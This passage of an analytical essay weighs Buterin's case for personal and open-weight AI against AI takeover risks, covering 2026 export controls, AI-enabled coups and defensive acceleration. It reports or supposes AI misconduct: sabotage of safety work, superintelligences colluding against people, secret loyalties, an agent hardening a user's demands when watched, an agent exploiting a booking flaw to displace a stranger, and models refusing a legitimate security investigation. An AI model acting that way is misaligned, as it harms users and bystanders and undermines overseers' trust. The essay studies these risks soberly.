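More worryingly for an AI meant to resist manipulation, all 13 models tested in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) got worse deals when the other side gave social cues. They conceded too much to a friendly opponent and became erratic under pressure.

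Most of these losses are small, so having a weaker agent looks like a disadvantage but not a disaster. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Anthropic tested people bargaining alone, though, and someone with no agent might do worse against a company's AI than someone with a mediocre agent.

### Would it still work against a superintelligence?

Critics of Buterin's proposal are mostly worried about AI far more capable than any in these experiments. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, objects that nobody may work out how to make an AI loyal in time. In the scenario's worst ending, the leading company wrongly thinks it has solved this problem. Others might find a solution later, but by then the leading AI could be sabotaging their work. A politician would have no trustworthy AI adviser to turn to, because the only comparable AI would be Chinese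 and just as disloyal.

This objection is strongest when the persuader is an AI that has escaped control. If the persuader is a government whose AI obeys it, somebody knows how to make a very capable AI obedient, and the method might spread. A weaker model may also be easier to keep loyal than a superintelligence. The wardens seem to have roughly followed their instructions, even though nobody has solved the general problem.

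Kokotajlo also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too big for defenders to overcome during an intelligence explosion. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

Buterin didn't join the discussion, but Tom Davidson, who wrote about one country outgrowing the world, defended parts of Buterin's view. Davidson replied that six months matters little if a takeover requires physical infrastructure that takes years to build. That is a fair point about factories and armies, but an AI that works by persuasion could use the phones people already have.

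Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, hadn't yet read Buterin's essay when he challenged people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead. Some people have developed psychosis after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where the AI is that talks them out of it and why nobody built it beforehand. Buterin's essay has a partial answer. He agrees that many of his countermeasures couldn't realistically be deployed quickly today, but says the scenario assumes a world with far greater powers.

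I think Yudkowsky is right about how people usually behave. Wachowiak and colleagues published their warden experiment ten months after Buterin's essay and called such countermeasures rare. A late defence is tolerable against scams, because there will always be more of them to stop, but it would be no use against a single decisive manipulation campaign.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued that in the scenario all the defensive tools would come from AI, and the best AIs would be on the attacker's side. Those AIs could fail to produce the tools that mattered, or produce poor ones. He added that even hundreds of competing companies might not help much, because they would train their models on similar data with similar methods.

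Davidson answered that an AI would risk exposing itself by holding back ideas for defences. A company could ask human experts for their best ideas and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI had missed something good, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo replied that people would never agree on what such an omission meant. He noted that OpenAI doesn't pursue every reform that might limit its own power, and few people treat this as proof of bad intent. Davidson also doubted that a company would put so much effort into checking.

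Another answer to Demski is that a superintelligence built in 2028 couldn't secretly weaken a personal AI that people had downloaded in 2026, unless it hacked their machines. But the old model would fall further behind each month, and its owner would eventually have to choose between a weak model and a newer one that might not act in their interests.

### Would people use it, and could it mislead them?

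Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such an assistant quickly would be very difficult. He thinks protecting the people who make the most important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and some company employees, may be enough. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs. Protecting them might prevent one disastrous decision, but it wouldn't protect the voters who choose the politicians.

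Some signs suggest that people would accept the help. Participants in the warden experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and 46 percent of the people Anthropic asked said they would pay for an agent like the one that traded for them. But Anthropic's participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company. People who are easy to deceive might be among the last to install a protective AI.

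Owners would also have to heed their AI's alerts without relying on them too much. If six out of seven alerts are false alarms, many people will start ignoring even the genuine ones. Others might stop thinking for themselves, as Rani and colleagues' participants may have done. The researchers suggest that AI that answers confidently encourages this more than AI that asks questions. So an assistant might do better to ask why the sender of a message is in such a hurry than to tell the owner it's a scam, though asking would be slower and more annoying.

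Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #125*, sees trust as the central difficulty. He accepts that a loyal AI would make its owner's contest with a superintelligence less hopeless, but says owners would have to trust their AI almost absolutely. He adds that even if the defence worked, AI would be telling people what to think.

A personal AI might also tell its owner what they want to hear. In the investment scenario, the warden reinforced some people's existing worries about losing money and treated honest advice to seek the best average return as possible manipulation. Years of this could convince someone that they had always been right and that everyone who disagreed was trying to trick them.

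Agents may also act tougher to impress their owners. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that negotiating agents turned flexible wishes into fixed demands in 17.35 percent of cases when the user was present, compared with 2.92 percent when the user was absent. One user described a figure as a strong target but not a minimum, and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". This may look like loyalty, but the user hadn't asked for it and could have lost a deal because of it.

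An assistant that hid suspicious messages could also isolate its owner. At the rate in the filtering example, it would hide about 3,600 innocent messages a year, some probably from friends or people with unwelcome but useful opinions. Labelling suspicious messages and leaving them readable would be safer, and would also let the owner notice when the assistant was wrong.

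## Would AI in many hands stop one power from dominating?

A personal AI may only be a useful adviser to its owner, but millions of them might make it harder for anyone to dominate a society. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin argues that it's still undecided whether the leading AI will be strong enough to overwhelm everyone else. That depends partly on how much capable AI others have, including people with laptops and the hospitals, cities and small countries that run open-weight models on their own computers.

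A power that wanted to dominate such a society would face many defenders who had made different choices, and there would be no single company or ministry to capture. It also couldn't disable their AI by cutting off a service. In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly people who rely on a company's model can lose access to it.

### When Washington cut off two models

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, including Americans.

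Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. It said the method had turned up only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish or explain the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the department used a 2018 law under which it can tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. It had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but none as broad as this.

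The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July.

People running an open-weight model on their own computers could still use it during the cut-off, but even those without one suffered little harm. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available, as were open models a few months behind, and that these could do most of the same work. European public services also didn't yet depend heavily on the best American models. A longer cut-off, once they did, would do much more damage.

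Open weights reduce dependence on foreign suppliers but don't end it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models swaps one dependency for another. A supplier of open weights can withhold its next model, but unlike the supplier of an online service, it can't withdraw models that users have already downloaded.

### Defenders with their own models

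The best real example of local AI in defence is Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The company wanted to use AI to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Brookings quotes the company naming Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused.

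Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. The model took hours to finish an analysis that would usually take days, and the stolen passwords in the log stayed on those machines. Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company used a Chinese model to defend itself against American models.

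Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so it had a reason to tell this story. It is also a technology company with its own servers, and GLM-5.2 is much too big for an ordinary laptop. Still, the case shows that a defender may need a model that nobody else can restrict, even if better ones exist.

### A seizure of power at home

A general who wants to seize the capital needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep the ministries running. Their refusal has ended many coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could replace these people, so that a small group could take power without them. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

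- The AI systems in the armed forces and government are loyal to one leader.
- A developer hides a secret loyalty in systems that other people then deploy.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Spreading AI widely helps most against the danger of one group having exclusive access to powerful systems. If judges, journalists and opposition parties have models nearly as good as the government's, they can look for signs of a plot to seize power and plan a response. Wide access helps much less against an army of robots that obey one person. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems, which a developer could do without publishing the weights.

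The June order shows how easily a government can decide who gets the best AI. Before lifting the controls, the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Nothing suggests that anyone planned to abuse this power, but officials acted through a private letter that Congress and the courts had no chance to examine beforehand.

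### Defensive acceleration

Having many defenders helps little if attacking is far easier than defending. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes defensive acceleration, which means people should speed up technologies that help them protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. If technology spreads widely but favours attack, he expects either constant danger or a strongman who offers protection and never leaves. People also have no protection against a central authority if it runs all the defences.

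His best-developed example is a pandemic, including one that an AI starts on purpose. Filters and ultraviolet lamps would clean the air in buildings, cheap sensors would detect infections within hours, and new treatments would strengthen the immune system. In *My response to AI 2027*, he guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, early warning by a factor of 3 and better immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

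A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to 0.8, and the outbreak would die out because each case would lead to less than one more. However, Buterin's range for the total reduction starts at tenfold, which would leave each case infecting 1.5 others, so measles would keep spreading. Coverage matters even more, because if the measures reached only half of the occasions on which people infect each other, each case would still infect about eight people. Whole cities have to install this defence, and a personal AI could do little more than tell its owner which restaurants have clean air.

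Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with all these defences. He thinks a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. That is plausible for a cautious attacker, but the multipliers are rough guesses, and an attacker could design a disease to get round the defences.

There is more evidence on cybersecurity. Buterin thinks defenders will eventually win, because developers will use AI to find nearly all the serious flaws in a program before releasing it. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, reports that Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September. He considers this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers, and expects the numbers to keep rising, then fall as the flaws run out.

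But AI can also study a repair and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it, so Schneier thinks people now have to update immediately. A small hospital that takes a month could be worse off than before. In the open letter they signed in August, AI companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Most of this progress came from very large companies with access to the best models, so it supports Buterin's optimism about defence more than his preference for decentralising it.

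Money for defensive technology is also scarce. One start-up programme inspired by the idea takes an option to invest $250,000 in each company, according to 80,000 Hours. Meta alone expects to spend $125 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

### Is six months too far behind?

Buterin argues that the world's second-strongest AI could protect people soon enough. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he says, the second-strongest can surely put some sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

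Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI could foil any particular plan, given time to prepare, but he worries that an AI with a six-month lead could come up with a plan the weaker one hadn't thought of. He also doubts that a friendly rival would still exist, because in his scenario the leading company has by then absorbed its competitors or driven them out of business.

Davidson answers that the factories and robots needed for a takeover would take years to build. He also sees this as a reason not to merge all the leading laboratories into one national project.

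The strength of Davidson's answer depends on how fast the factories multiply. If robot production doubles every year, a six-month lead gives the leader about 1.4 times as many robots. If it doubles every two months, the leader has eight times as many, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. Davidson is probably right if production doubles yearly, which is already far faster than any industry has sustained for long, but he would be wrong if it doubled monthly. The defenders also have to build things, and his answer doesn't cover attacks made entirely with software, which need no factories.

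The two sides also mean different things by success. Kokotajlo accepts that local defences might prevent a single decisive attack, and suspects that real events would be messier than his scenario. But he points out that a country whose power grid survived every cyberattack could still lose a war. In his example, France would also have to defeat the leading AI's drones and robots, which the American and Chinese economies had built together.

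### A hundred million laptops are not a data centre

People might try to close the gap by pooling their own computers. A gaming machine with a top graphics processor can do roughly 10^14 operations a second, and an Nvidia H100 data centre chip roughly 10^15, so a hundred million such machines would match ten million H100s on paper. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. The pool would therefore match about nine data centres of that size.

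But few people own a machine like that. An ordinary recent laptop can do perhaps a tenth as much, and its owner needs it during the day. The table shows how much these limits reduce the total.

| What people contribute | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|
| 100 million gaming machines, all day | 10 million |
| 100 million ordinary laptops, all day | 1 million |
| The same laptops for eight hours a day | 330,000 |
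| The same, if one owner in ten takes part | 33,000 |

The last figure is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, the Chinese data centre. Newer Nvidia chips do more than twice as much computing as an H100, so the gap keeps growing.

Even that total exaggerates what the pool could do, because the laptops couldn't work as one system. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory for each, or 45 terabytes in all. Just storing that would take nearly 1,900 laptops with 24 GB of graphics memory each. Running the model at 4 bits per parameter would take 59. Each token would have to pass through all 59 in turn, so the model would stop responding if any one of them were closed. At a fiftieth of a second per step, each token would also take more than a second, while Buterin's laptop produces 90 tokens a second with its own small model.

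Training requires machines to exchange far more data. One full update for a model with 35 billion parameters is about 70 GB. A home connection uploading at 50 megabits a second would take three hours to send it, while an H100 could send it to a neighbouring chip in about a sixth of a second. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (2023) reduces this traffic by letting groups of machines train separately for hundreds of steps before sharing results. It cut traffic about 500-fold in tests on small models, but each group still needs enough memory for the whole model.

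Home computers can work together effectively on tasks that split into independent pieces. In 2020, volunteers' computers running Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, together passed 10^18 operations a second. On paper, only about 1,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips would match that speed. People can check their own messages or software without pooling computers.

So personal machines can run many modest defensive AIs, but they can't combine to form the second-strongest AI. Only a company or government with its own data centres could provide that, and Buterin's claim about timing depends on at least one such company or government being willing to protect everyone else.

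### Missiles, blockades and exclusion

A country where many people have loyal AIs can still run out of fuel if a stronger navy blockades its ports. The AIs might help people organise rationing better and panic less, but an AI on a laptop can't shoot down a missile. Countries with nuclear weapons have another way to deter such attacks, and countries without them need allies.

Local AI doesn't do much about economic exclusion either. The Centre for Future Generations puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 5 to 6 percent and America's at about 75 percent. Free models don't change those shares, and a country that can't buy chips will eventually run out of good machines to run the models on. Open weights can soften the first months of an embargo, because businesses keep the AI they already have. June's experience suggests this has some value as long as the best open models stay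 close to the frontier.

### Nobody can recall a published model

The Commerce Department could make Fable 5 unavailable within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. No order could have removed a model that people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints. For example, a government might stop cloud companies from hosting the model, though existing copies would keep working.

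The feature that protects users from a cut-off therefore also keeps a dangerous model in circulation. The best answer is to test a model before publishing it, and to publish it some months after equally capable closed models have come out. Open models already lag behind closed ones, which gives companies some time to repair their software. A delay helps less against biological threats, because new vaccines and air filters take much longer than a software update.

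The US government has little power to enforce a delay. Its testing framework doesn't restrict open models after release, and Chinese developers don't have to take part. A source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### What people have done with open models

Criminals and terrorists can remove an open model's safeguards and run it where no company will see them. Lopez Conte (2026) warns that policy hasn't kept up with this risk in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, a paper written for the UN's disarmament research institute. The US government's tests of DeepSeek also showed how easily users can get round such safeguards.

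The best-documented harm is sexual abuse imagery of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has reported since 2023 that offenders make it with open image generators on their own computers. In 2023, criminals sold WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam emails that was reportedly based on an open model. Chinese influence operators also favour open models, according to OpenAI.

Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus that uses open-weight models to break into computers and then runs those models on the machines it has infected. That means switching off an attacker's account wouldn't always end an attack. Researchers built the virus as a demonstration, so it isn't evidence that criminals have one.

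No open-weight model is publicly known to have enabled a mass-casualty attack. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind as a credible danger that hasn't happened yet. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because nobody monitors what people do with a model at home.

Closed models can also be misused. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. But Anthropic could see what they were doing, ban their accounts and warn the victims, which the developer of an open model couldn't have done. Most people who defend open weights on safety grounds have to argue that the extra defenders outweigh this lost ability to intervene. That seems plausible for cybersecurity but is much harder to believe for biological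 weapons, because one successful attacker could do more harm than thousands of amateur defenders could prevent.

Personal AI can also harm people without any criminal intent. Schneier tells of an Australian who asked his OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and removed a stranger from the waiting list, which moved its owner up from fourth to third. An AI that serves only its owner may act against people who are in its owner's way. Millions of such AIs could make a society harder for one power to dominate, but they could also make it harder to live in.

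### Helping a rival, and slowing down

Supporters of racing object that published weights let a rival use the leader's work for free. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open models is narrowing the gap with the United States. But the strongest open-weight models are currently Chinese, so American companies can learn from them too.

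Keeping a model closed doesn't fully protect a lead either. The Trump administration has accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, of copying an Anthropic model by training on its answers, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration still supports open weights. The Decoder reports that officials considered sanctions and bans against Chinese open models, then backed off after objections from Silicon Valley. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership depends more on an open ecosystem spreading through the economy than on any single frontier model. Microsoft sells the cloud computing that many businesses would use to run open models.

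Open weights could also undermine an agreed slowdown. If a frontier developer published its best model just before a pause, thousands of groups could keep improving it. But they would struggle to train a much stronger successor without large data centres, so limits on hardware might work even if limits on models didn't.

Buterin suggests building industrial AI chips that run only if they receive weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If those bodies stopped signing, the world's computing power would fall by 90 to 99 percent, which he would use to gain a year or two at a critical moment. Laptops would be exempt, so people would keep their personal AI during the pause. He admits that armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe, would also try to exempt themselves.

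### Other ways to spread power

Competition between several laboratories already limits what any one of them can do. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to GPT-5.5 the same evening. But competition gives little protection against a government with power over all of them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

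Competition also wouldn't necessarily protect people from the AIs themselves. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Finnveden warned that several superintelligences with the wrong goals might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead, since one defector could expose the rest. He thought people could make more credible offers because courts and contracts would back them. Finnveden replied that people probably wouldn't offer enough, and at some point wouldn't be able to tell which AI was telling the truth.

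Public or allied projects would put some of the strongest AI under different governments. They would be a more direct response to the June order than laptops are, because an allied data centre could run a far better model. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal, and calls for more European autonomy. AI Frontiers suggests that middle powers pool their purchasing, as European governments did to build the Eurofighter jet.

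The obstacle is cost. Meta's $125 billion is more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the middle powers have other leverage. The chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and American laboratories need more computing power than they can easily get at home. A Europe that hosted many of their data centres would be harder to cut off. Hosting them seems more achievable in the next few years than building a European model to rival the best American ones.

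Shared international control goes furthest, since no country would have the strongest AI to itself. Kokotajlo prefers this approach and thinks it could work even if attack is generally easier than defence. He compares it to the UN Security Council, which he doesn't consider a dangerous concentration of power. Noah Weinberger, a politics student, replied that the United States and China can each veto anything the Council does, and expected middle powers to make separate agreements with each other instead. Kokotajlo also agrees with Buterin that hostility to open models has become riskier.

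Any shared authority would also have to be trustworthy. Under Buterin's scheme, nobody could keep the world's AI data centres running without approval from all three bodies, which would stop one country from carrying on alone. But any one of the three could shut them all down, or threaten to unless it got something it wanted.
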